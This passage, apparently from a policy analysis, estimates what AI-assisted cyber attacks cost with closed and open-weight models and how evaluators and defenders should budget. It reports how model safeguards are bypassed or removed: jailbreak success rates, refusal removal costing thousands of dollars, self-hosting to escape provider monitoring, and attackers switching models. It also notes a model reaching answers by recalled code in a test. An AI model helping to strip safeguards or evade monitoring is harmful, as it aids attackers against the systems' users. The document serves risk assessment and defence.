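Each provider sees only the part of a campaign that uses its own models. In the espionage case, Anthropic could observe the group's use of Claude but not its use of other models. The September 2026 report describes a network of fake dating apps that used other developers' models for part of its work. Anthropic shared its findings with those developers. Such sharing can raise q at several providers at once.

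Stronger safeguards at one company may also send attackers to another. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber capabilities from Fable because the safeguards interfered. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another US developer's model because they considered the safeguards on both weaker.

Musser's limit applies here too, since the defences on one model can add no more to an attacker's expenses than the cost of switching to the next best model. An evaluator should therefore calculate (c + qA)/p for every model that could carry out the attacker's task and use the lowest result.

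## What open weights remove, and what they leave

If an attacker can download a model and run it privately, no provider can close the account, so q is zero and the cost per success falls from (c + qA)/p to c/p. An hourly bill for hardware also replaces the price per token in c. The success rate p rises if the attacker removes the model's refusals, and falls if the open-weight model is less capable than the closed one it replaces.

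### Where the model runs

An attacker can run an open-weight model in three ways. They can use a commercial host, which bills by the token, as a closed provider does. They can rent accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, by the hour and load the model onto them. Or they can buy the chips, after which they need no supplier.

| Defence | Commercial host | Rented accelerators | Owned hardware |
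|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | The host can set them | Only the hardware's speed | Only the hardware's speed |
| Account caps | The host can cap spending | The rental company can cap spending or machines | None |
| Monitoring | The host can log and screen requests | The rental company sees payments and hours, but usually not the text | None |
| Bans | The host can close the account | The rental company can close the account | None |
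| Recall | The host can drop the model, but others may keep it | Not possible | Not possible |

A commercial host can use every defence a closed provider can, but the model's developer can't force it to. Hosts may also differ in what they screen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers instead of using a hosted service. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that tests through hosted services might give different results, especially on safeguards. An evaluator therefore has to estimate q separately for each host.

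A company that rents out accelerators may learn of misuse only when a victim or the police contact it. If it then closes the account, the attacker loses time and perhaps a deposit but keeps the model.

The loss of monitoring may matter more than the loss of rate limits. The security writer Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that logging was the main drawback of closed models for attackers, because a provider that later discovered an attacker would have a record of their methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this held attackers back until GLM-5.2 was released. The argument is plausible for spies, who lose most from exposure. It is weaker for ordinary criminals, since Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts shows that many people used a closed model for cyber attacks despite the logs.

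A developer can't recall open weights after release because people can copy and redistribute them, as AISI points out. The developer also can't fix weak safeguards in copies that people already have. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but an attacker can ignore the terms.

Open weights leave the target's own defences in place. Crosley reports that when AISI ran a frontier model against a copy of its research platform, one basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing the agent did, while a more advanced monitor flagged some of its behaviour as abnormal. An attacker with a private model still has to get past such monitors, check the results and, for a biological project, do the laboratory work.

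### What happens to built-in refusals

According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Zhipu said it had protected GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights, so anyone else who hosts the model has to decide whether to add screening and monitoring.

The training gives limited protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. According to Crosley, an Anthropic team with no experience of the task removed the refusals altogether in about 2,200 GPU hours, for roughly $4,400, and Anthropic estimates $1,200 for an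 experienced team. Several developers published modified copies within days of the release, so a later attacker may pay nothing for the removal.

Many attackers would not need a modified copy. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. CAISI tested the model with its safeguards in place and describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

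### The price of a self-hosted token

An attacker who rents or owns hardware pays for time, so the price of a token depends on how many tokens the hardware produces in that time:

Price per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ millions of tokens served per hour

A machine that costs $20 an hour and serves 10,000 tokens a second will serve 36 million tokens an hour if it is never idle, at about $0.56 per million. If it is busy only a tenth of the time, the cost rises to $5.56 per million, because the attacker pays for the idle hours too. A commercial host avoids most of this waste by filling its machines with many customers' requests.

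Real rental prices are in the same range. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* cites $3.79 an hour for one Nvidia H200 accelerator and says that GLM-5.3 needs eight, or about $30 an hour. Eight is a reasonable number. GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, which take up about 700 gigabytes at one byte each, and eight H200s hold about 1,130. (The 306 gigabytes that Tom's Hardware gives for the weights is too low for a model of that size.)

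Throughput is much less certain. Tom's Hardware assumes 100 tokens a second, at which rate 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. It concludes that this cost may be the biggest hurdle for attackers.

Like Breunig's $12,500, the $8,422 figure is calculated as if every token were output. In the illustrative run, only 1 million of the 100 million tokens are output, and most of the rest are cache reads. At 100 output tokens a second, the server would generate those 1 million tokens in 2.8 hours, at a cost of $84.

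A server can also work on many runs at once, which raises its total output well above what one run receives. The table gives the cost of the illustrative run at different assumed total throughputs, with the server priced at $30.32 an hour.

| Output of the whole server, tokens per second | Cost per run | Time for 1,000 runs on one server |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $84 | 116 days |
| 183 | $46 | 63 days |
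| 500 | $17 | 23 days |
| 2,000 | $4 | 6 days |

These are minimum costs, because they leave out the time the server spends reading new text and waiting for tools. Still, self-hosting becomes cheaper than AISI's $46 estimate for GLM-5.2 at a throughput of only 183 tokens a second. Server capacity replaces the rate limit, as the last column shows. An attacker in a hurry has to rent more servers, at about $730 a day each.

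One real session from Anthropic's tests can be compared with these assumptions. A researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about two known browser flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and it cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Tom's Hardware estimates that the $20.40 paid for 100 million to 300 million tokens, or 3,500 to 10,400 a second, most of them presumably cached.

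Eight hours on the $30-an-hour server would have cost $243. At the estimated token count, that is $0.81 to $2.43 per million tokens, about 12 times Zhipu's price. The attacker would need to run 12 such sessions at once to break even, or fewer if the smaller model fits on fewer accelerators. Self-hosting therefore saves money only for large campaigns. For a single session, the attacker pays more in exchange for privacy.

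### Fixed costs and owned machines

Setting up a private server takes skilled work. If it takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, it adds $4,000 to the cost of a single run, but only $4 per run over 1,000 runs. If self-hosting then costs $17 per run and a commercial host charges $46, the attacker recovers the $4,000 after about 140 runs. An attacker who also pays to remove the model's refusals, at Anthropic's figure of $4,400, needs about 290 runs. If that figure is for the Flash version, as Tom's Hardware reports, removing the full model's refusals would probably cost more.

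An attacker in RAND's lowest budget tier, with $1,000, can rent the eight accelerators for 33 hours. At 100 tokens a second, that is enough time for about 12 of the illustrative runs, one after another, the same number $1,000 would buy on Claude Fable 5.2. A criminal group with $1 million could rent 45 of these eight-accelerator servers for a month.

Buying a server makes sense only for an attacker with steady work for it. Assuming a server costs $300,000 and uses $1.50 of electricity an hour, the buyer has to keep it busy for about 14 months before it becomes cheaper than renting. An attacker who already owns one, such as a state laboratory, pays only for electricity, which comes to less than a dollar per run at 500 output tokens a second. An attacker using a hijacked server doesn't pay for electricity either.

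### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models' cyber abilities in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also gave each model ten runs on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

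| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results on short tasks | Cost per task, closed | Cost per task, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | $12.50 | $0.28 |

As before, the costs cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The pattern was similar for a run of 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 on either Opus model (mostly for cache reads), $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI calculated the open models' costs from their developers' advertised prices but ran the models elsewhere, so its own computing costs may have differed.

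The gap was wider on the simulated network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models even at release. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. In the second case, better software around the model might let it continue. AISI says its setup probably underestimated the open models slightly.

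### Kimi K3's one completion in ten

Six days after that comparison, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released on 16 July and whose weights were due by the end of the month. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, the first time an open-weight model had done so in AISI's published tests. The table compares this result with those of other models. The prices for Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 are estimates based on the same token mix as before, and the Kimi K3 estimate assumes that cache reads cost a tenth of its $3 input price.

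| Model | Weights | Average steps out of 32 | Runs completed | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 | Not published |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 | About $430 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 | About $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | None | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 | None | $46 |
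| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | Fewer than Sonnet 4.5 | None | $1.19 |

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* identifies OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the strongest model in AISI's July results, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

If Kimi K3's true success rate were 10%, each success would cost about $500 on average, and an attacker would need 29 runs, costing about $1,450, for a 95% chance of at least one success. The later version of Mythos Preview, which completed 6 of 10 runs, would need four runs, costing about $1,720, for the same chance. The less reliable open model would cost about as much as the most capable closed model of the spring. But the 10% estimate rests on only one success in ten runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, or a cost per success between about $110 and $20,000.

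The agencies conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it access to the network. It did much worse at building exploits. On ExploitBench, a test of 41 flaws in the engine that runs scripts in Chrome, it never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved this on 20 flaws on average. An attacker who needed a new exploit would therefore have had little use for Kimi K3 in July, even if its runs were cheap.

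### The September assessments of GLM-5.3

That changed at the end of August, when Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3. CAISI assessed the model on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the US frontier across its cyber tests. Kumari notes that the US models in the comparison included some that only vetted users can access.

In Anthropic's assessment, which followed on 29 September, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its ability to build exploits, and an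 open-weight model with a similar score appeared less than five months later.

Anthropic's report deserves some caution because the company sells closed models and loses business to open ones. But Kumari reports that its findings on capability broadly match those of CAISI, which has no product to sell.

GLM-5.3's results on longer attacks are less impressive. It completed three of Irregular's thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* points out that the scenarios were not identical. Crosley had found no published run of GLM-5.3 on The Last Ones by early October.

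Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 sometimes recalled the code it was supposed to examine. The company hid flaws in open-source software and asked the model to find them. Recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), though in some of those runs it only supported a finding the model had already made. Closed models also recall code, so the comparison between models may still hold. But success rates on public code may be too high to use in estimating the cost of attacking private software.

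### A test with a fixed computing budget

These assessments mostly measure a model as its developer released it, but someone who holds the weights can also spend money on improving the agent. Wei and colleagues tested this in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), which gives the attacker a fixed amount of computing to use on more attempts, longer runs or changes to the agent. With eight hours on one H100 accelerator and no outside help, they raised success on a set of practice hacking tasks by more than 40% relative to the starting point. Eight hours cost about $30 at the H200 rental price above.

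The study is early and its tasks were fairly easy, so the 40% is weak evidence about 2026 models. Its approach is still useful because it fixes the attacker's budget and then looks for the best way to spend it. The paper also separates targets that reset after a failure from those that keep traces of each attempt. On the second kind, the attacker can't simply try again, and part of the budget loses its value.

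### Whether caps on closed models still matter

If anyone can download a model that builds exploits and answers every request, whether restrictions on closed models still matter depends on how much worse the open model is at the attacker's task. Musser's limit, the cost of switching to the next best model, supports the view that they don't.

Suppose a closed model succeeds in 30% of runs at $79 each, so a success costs about $263. If an open model succeeds in 0.3% of runs at $46 each, a success costs about $15,300. Monitoring and caps on the closed model can then raise the attacker's cost per success by about $15,000 before the open model becomes cheaper. If the open model succeeds in 10% of runs, a success costs $460, and the defences can raise the cost by only about $200 before the attacker would save money by switching.

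Caps on closed models therefore hinder attackers on tasks that closed models can do and open models can't yet. These tasks now include long, multi-stage attacks, where closed models have their largest lead. They probably no longer include much of the exploit development that Mythos Preview could do in April. For that work, tight caps hinder honest customers more than they hinder attackers.

The lead is temporary, but a few months can help defenders. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months, a four-month delay removes 60% of the targets and a seven-month delay removes 80%. Vetted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws before an open model caught up. As with rate limits, the delay matters little to someone who wants harmful information.

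Defenders of caps also argue that weaker models stall however much an attacker spends. AISI's results partly support this: GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of The Last Ones, then stopped making progress. If DeepSeek V4-Pro can't complete the attack at all, spending $85,000 on 71,000 runs would gain an attacker nothing. But ten failed runs don't show that it can't, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Even at a rate of 0.3%, a success would cost only about $400 on average, at $1.19 per run. Evaluators could settle much of this with 1,000 runs, for about $1,200. If all of them failed, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%.

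The argument that hardware costs money is the weakest reply. The expense stops some amateurs from running the largest models privately, but it wouldn't stop a criminal group, let alone a state. Even those amateurs can pay a commercial host $46 or less to run the same model, or use a smaller model that needs fewer chips.

### The defenders' case for open weights

Defenders can download the same models, and AISI lists several advantages for them. An organisation can host an open-weight model privately, so it sends no data about its weaknesses to a provider. It can adapt the model to its own systems, and no company can change or withdraw the version it relies on. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

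The other main argument is about access. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted Mythos models and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. This argument has some force, because Anthropic's middle tier of verified access is open only to organisations and requires background checks. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may find it much easier to download a model. Anthropic's researchers showed the benefit when they used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and reported them to its maintainers.

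Saxe considers GLM-5.2 an emergency but doesn't conclude that developers should restrict models more. Saxe argues that because attackers already have a capable model they can run privately, withholding stronger closed models mainly hurts defenders. Saxe would tolerate some attackers using those models too, because providers monitor their use around the clock.

Open weights most help organisations that can act on what a model finds. Cheap runs help a defender only if someone has time to check the reports, write the fixes and install them. An attacker can use a single flaw as soon as the exploit works, so the benefit to defenders depends largely on how fast they patch.

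## Using the estimate to set test budgets, review dates and defensive spending

An estimate of the attacker's bill helps a developer or regulator decide how much to spend on testing a model and when to test it again. It also helps organisations decide how much to spend on searching their own systems for flaws.

### Matching the test to the attacker

The second of RAND's five attacker tiers is a skilled individual with $10,000. A developer worried about such an attacker needs to know what $10,000 of inference would achieve. At $79 per run of 100 million tokens, $10,000 buys 126 runs. AISI also links testing to particular attackers, treating elicitation (getting the best performance out of a model) partly as a way to model threat actors.

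Even if every test run fails, an evaluator who spends only as much as the attacker would can't show that the attacker is likely to fail. After 126 failures at one task, the true success rate could still be about 2.3%, and at that rate an attacker who bought 126 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker's chance is below 50%, the evaluator needs about 4.3 times as many failed runs as the attacker can afford, which costs about $43,000. Showing that it is below 10% takes 28 times as many runs as the attacker can afford and costs about $280,000.

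Few evaluators can pay that for a single task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one leaderboard cost $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per attempt. Evaluators are also short of time. AISI finds that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while developers release models more often.

Evaluators can learn more from the same budget by pooling failures across tasks of similar difficulty, or by recording how far each run got. A model that always stops at step 11 of a 32-step attack is probably further from success than one that often reaches step 30, even if neither has ever completed the attack.

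### The minimum informative budget

Evaluators also have to decide how many tokens each run may use. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that more tokens would not extend a model's reach. McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. With a smaller budget, a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

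AISI has not published a rule for deciding when reach has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues use one for average success that could serve as a starting point. They compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap and convert the difference into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens:

Remaining growth = [score at cap − score at half the cap] ÷ log₁₀(2)

One definition of weak growth is a gain of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 58% with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million is gaining at a rate of 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so a test that ends at 50 million stops too early.

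Gains should be converted to points per tenfold increase in budget because a small gain between two similar budgets can look like a plateau. On TerminalBench, raising the token budget from 7.3 million to 10 million added only 1.3 points, but that is a rate of about 9 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues counted all six models as still improving on this benchmark.

Chance can also easily change the rule's result. Growth of one point per tenfold increase means only 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 70 tasks and five runs per task, 0.3 points is about one successful run out of 350. An evaluator therefore needs either many more runs or a less strict rule.

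The minimum informative budget appears to be at most 16,000 tokens for medical conversations. For AISI's short cyber tasks, it is probably above 50 million tokens, because all ten models were still improving at that cap.

The minimum informative budget may be lower or higher than the attacker's budget:

- If reach stops rising at 5 million tokens, the evaluator can spend the rest of the money on more attempts instead of longer runs, even when the attacker is a state.
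- If reach is still rising at the most the attacker could spend on one run, the result applies to that attacker but understates what a richer one could do.
- If the evaluator's money runs out before either point, a low score gives little reassurance about the attacker.

MIRI finds that the largest useful token budget grows over time, so a budget that was informative for one model may be too small for its successor. AISI now tests at several budgets and reports both reach and reliability at each, so readers can tell a weak model from an underfunded test. It is not yet known whether low-budget runs can predict the results of high-budget ones.

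### What rules and company frameworks require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions attackers' resources and inference, but the relevant passages give no figure for either. Signatories to the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), recognise that risk assessment should include "the computing resources available at inference" as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code's provisions on elicitation require testing to match the capabilities of potential misuse actors, for example by adapting the compute used in a test.

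According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can follow the code or show compliance in another way, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that some cyber tests of 2025 models had flexible token limits, and that some test results on biological and other weapons came from five attempts per task. Five attempts may realistically represent an attacker with a few dollars, but not a criminal group.

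Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from 8 July) describes attackers in more detail. The table compares its thresholds with the code's passage on testing.

| Document and subject | Attacker | Money mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, elicitation | Potential misuse actors | None |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | None |
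| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | "A well-resourced team" | "Millions of dollars" for the programme |
| Anthropic, automated research | Any users, including those backed by leading states | None |

The third row comes closest to giving a budget. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. That is more specific than the "moderately resourced state programs" in a threshold Anthropic added in March 2025. But the example doesn't include how much of the money would go on inference. One evaluator might assume $10,000 and another $1 million, and they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

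A threshold can include a cost. Anthropic's models would meet its threshold for automated research if, for example, they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, which it defines as within a factor of 5. A misuse threshold could similarly be set at completing a stated task for less than $10,000, with at least a 50% chance of success, at prices on a stated date.

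The EU's test for which models face the strictest legal duties also leaves out inference. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter warned, in a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, that this threshold might soon stop working as intended. One reason may be that extra inference can make up for less training. If, as MIRI's results suggest, about 25 times more inference can offset a tenfold cut in training, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could match one trained with twice the threshold by using about three times as much inference. The exchange rate varies between tasks, so this is only a rough guide.

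### How long a test result lasts

Suppose a developer spends $10,000 per task on a test, sees no successes, and concludes that an amateur with $1,000 could not do the task. If the price of that capability falls tenfold a year, the same effort will cost $1,000 after one year. After that, the amateur can go further than the test did, so the result needs a date as well as a budget.

With T as the amount spent per task and B as the actor's budget, the earlier projection formula shows how long the result covers that actor:

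t = ln(T / B) / ln(r)

| Annual factor r | Cost of the same effort after one year | Time until $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2,000 | 17 months |
| 10 | $1,000 | 12 months |
| 50 | $200 | 7 months |

For a skilled individual with $10,000, T equals B and the result has no margin at all, even on the day of the test.

The evaluator can also choose the review date first and calculate the spending needed:

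Test budget = B × r^t

With B = $10,000, r = 10 and a review after six months, the test should cover about $32,000 of effort at today's prices, or about $71,000 if r = 50. This is how much effort the attacker could buy by the review date. These sums don't include the multipliers for failed runs.

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*. A price that falls tenfold a year drops by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six, while one that falls fiftyfold a year drops by a factor of 2.7 in three months and 7.1 in six. If a test has a threefold margin, a review every six months is therefore frequent enough for an established capability but may be too slow for a new one.

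The factor r describes the cheapest model that can do the work, which may come from another company. The price of an individual model falls much more slowly, by about 7% a year in the index discussed earlier. At that rate, repeating the $10,000 effort on the same model after a year would cost $9,300. A regulator estimating what attackers can do with any model should therefore use r, but a developer should use its own price list to estimate what its model adds.

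Events such as a large price cut, a release of the weights or better agent software call for an earlier review. The sample framework in METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), written for developers who follow the EU code, sets safety margins and trigger points for light and full evaluations. Developers could add a trigger based on price, such as a threefold fall in the cost of a standard run since the last full test.

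### Must defenders outspend attackers?

Breunig argues that software owners should search their own systems for flaws and spend more tokens on it than attackers do. The argument has four main steps:

1. Finding an exploit is a clearly defined search, and the searcher can verify success.
2. Models make more progress as they spend more tokens, with no sign of diminishing returns at 100 million.
3. Attackers and defenders can run the same search, so the side that spends more should find more.
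4. Cheaper tokens don't remove the need to outspend attackers, because the market value of an exploit determines how much they will spend.

The first step is more accurate for attackers than for defenders. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week audit of a test copy of the institute's own research platform. The institute first had models review the source code. This method was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but an engineer who knew the code found that many of the flaws were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit. Because the reports had to be checked, this method took the most human time.

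AISI also had a model probe the running system by itself, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. Both methods found the same unexpected weakness, which let an ordinary user access other people's data. One model found the five-step attack for under £150 in tokens. These methods took more preparation, but their findings were more conclusive.

The second step has largely held up. Crosley notes that by July 2026, four publicly released closed models and one open-weight model had finished the simulated attack Breunig based the argument on. But finishing one simulated attack is different from finding every serious flaw in a company's software, and nobody has shown that the search for flaws improves with spending at the same rate.

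The conclusion that defenders must outspend attackers doesn't follow from the third step alone, because a flaw that the defender has fixed is useless to every attacker. Suppose each run has a chance f of finding a particular flaw. The defender makes D runs first and fixes whatever they find, and the attacker then makes A runs. The chance that the attacker finds the flaw is

(1 − f)^D × [1 − (1 − f)^A]

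| Defender's runs | f = 1%, attacker makes 100 runs | f = 1%, attacker makes 1,000 | f = 0.1%, attacker makes 100 | f = 0.1%, attacker makes 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 100% | 10% | 63% |
| 300 | 3% | 5% | 7% | 47% |
| 1,000 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% | 4% | 23% |

If the defender makes 300 runs looking for the easier flaw, even an attacker with unlimited money has only a 5% chance of success, so the defender doesn't need to match the attacker's thousand runs. For the harder flaw, 300 runs achieve little, and Breunig's rule is closer to the truth. Even equal spending may not be enough. If a system had ten of these harder flaws and each side made 1,000 runs, the attacker would have a 93% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed.

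The fourth step correctly describes the motives of a profit-seeking attacker, though not those of a state that wants secrets. But falling token prices can help a defender whose spending stays the same. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the defender's 300 runs become 3,000 and the attacker's 1,000 become 10,000. The attacker's chance of finding the harder flaw then falls from 47% to 5%. This assumes that the defender searches first, fixes everything it finds and adds no new flaws. Software changes constantly, so the defender has to keep searching. Breunig therefore proposes a separate hardening phase after development and review.

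Defenders can also share the cost. Breunig argues that companies that use the same open-source software can together search it more thoroughly than any one of them could afford to search its own code. If 1,000 companies each paid for one $79 run, they would reach the last row of the table. But each company would prefer the others to pay, and a flaw in widely used software is worth more to attackers.

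No defender knows f in advance, but repeated findings provide some evidence about it. If a search has produced 200 confirmed findings, counting repeats, and ten of the flaws have appeared only once, about 5% (10 divided by 200) of further findings are likely to be new. When that share gets close to zero, more runs with the same model and method are probably wasted, although a better model may still find new flaws.

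### Covering everything while attackers choose

The second argument is that attackers can concentrate their spending. It appears in *Tipping the Scales* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. Older automated security tools needed little computing, so defenders could use them everywhere. The most capable AI needs much more, so defenders may be unable to afford it for all their systems, while attackers can still afford it for the one they choose to attack. An expert consultation by the US National Academies describes the same asymmetry and says attackers "need only succeed once".

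AISI's whole audit used less than £1,000 of tokens. An organisation with 200 similar platforms could audit them all for less than £200,000 in tokens, but at two weeks each, one team would need almost eight years. An attacker would have to examine only one platform. The asymmetry CNAS describes is therefore real, but the audit suggests that at these prices it comes mostly from the shortage of people who can run the search and check the results.

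The best available capability keeps getting more expensive to use, as CNAS argues, but the price of any fixed capability falls quickly. A defender can therefore use an older, cheaper model everywhere and the newest one only on the most valuable systems. This is a reasonable compromise because AISI found something worth fixing with every model it tried.

Attackers may also need to succeed more than once. The attack on AISI's platform depended on five steps, and fixing any one of them would have broken that particular chain. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, the chain would succeed only 33% of the time. Each step also gives defenders another chance to detect the attack. AISI's more advanced monitoring flagged unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to assume credentials, though a basic commercial system flagged nothing.

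These replies assume an organisation with competent staff and up-to-date systems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that most companies depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow good practice. Such a company gains little from a longer list of flaws. It would do better to spend the money on installing existing patches, replacing old systems or paying a supplier to do both.

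The balance between offence and defence therefore differs between organisations and kinds of attack. CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI may affect the balance and concludes that no single answer covers them all.

### Extra spending on investigations

Defenders also have to investigate attacks that have already happened. In *Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026), Kassianik, Nelson and Singer compared how spending affected models' scores on 39 practice hacking challenges and on 31 questions about two attacks recorded in a company's computer logs. They ran each model three times on each task, then calculated how much of its score depended on spending more than $0.80 per attempt.

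| Model | Gain on hacking challenges (points) | Gain on log investigation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that offensive work benefits from extra compute, while investigations depend more on choosing the right searches. Opus 4.8 had the highest investigation score, 93.9%, with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek V4 Flash made 4,450 calls and scored 73.0%. Doubling DeepSeek's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only to 73.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

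The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. GPT-5.5 gained more on investigations than on hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro could not have gained on the hacking challenges, because its cap there was $0.75. Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on investigations. DeepSeek V4 Flash spent slightly less in total with the higher cap ($39 instead of $44), so the comparison doesn't show whether spending more would have helped. A limit on the number of messages also cut off 14 of its 93 attempts at the higher cap.

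The investigation data are public and old, so the answers may have been in the models' training data. Given only the questions and no logs, Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. Scores on these data therefore overstate how well the models would investigate a new attack, and a larger budget helps less when a model has memorized the answer.

The study also doesn't refute Breunig's argument, which is about finding flaws before an attacker does. That work resembles the hacking challenges, where two of the four models gained clearly from extra spending. So a security team could reasonably give its flaw searches large token budgets and its investigations small ones, then raise the investigation budget only if it sees in its own logs that longer runs find more.

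An attacker's access to a model can matter more than their budget. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts at the hacking challenges and solved 9.4% of the 117. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference to verification, because other things may have changed between the two sets of runs and Sol's investigation score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%.

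### Spending compute to protect the model itself

An AI provider can also spend inference on resisting attacks. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported an early test of this idea in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They let the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini think for longer while an attacker tried to mislead them, and gave the models no special training against the attacks.

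On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic or ignoring instructions planted on a web page, more reasoning often lowered the success rate of attacks, in many cases to almost zero at the highest levels. It did not reliably lower the rate on requests for harmful information, where an attacker could often find a version of the request that did not clearly break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues explain that extra reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but can't fix an ambiguous one.

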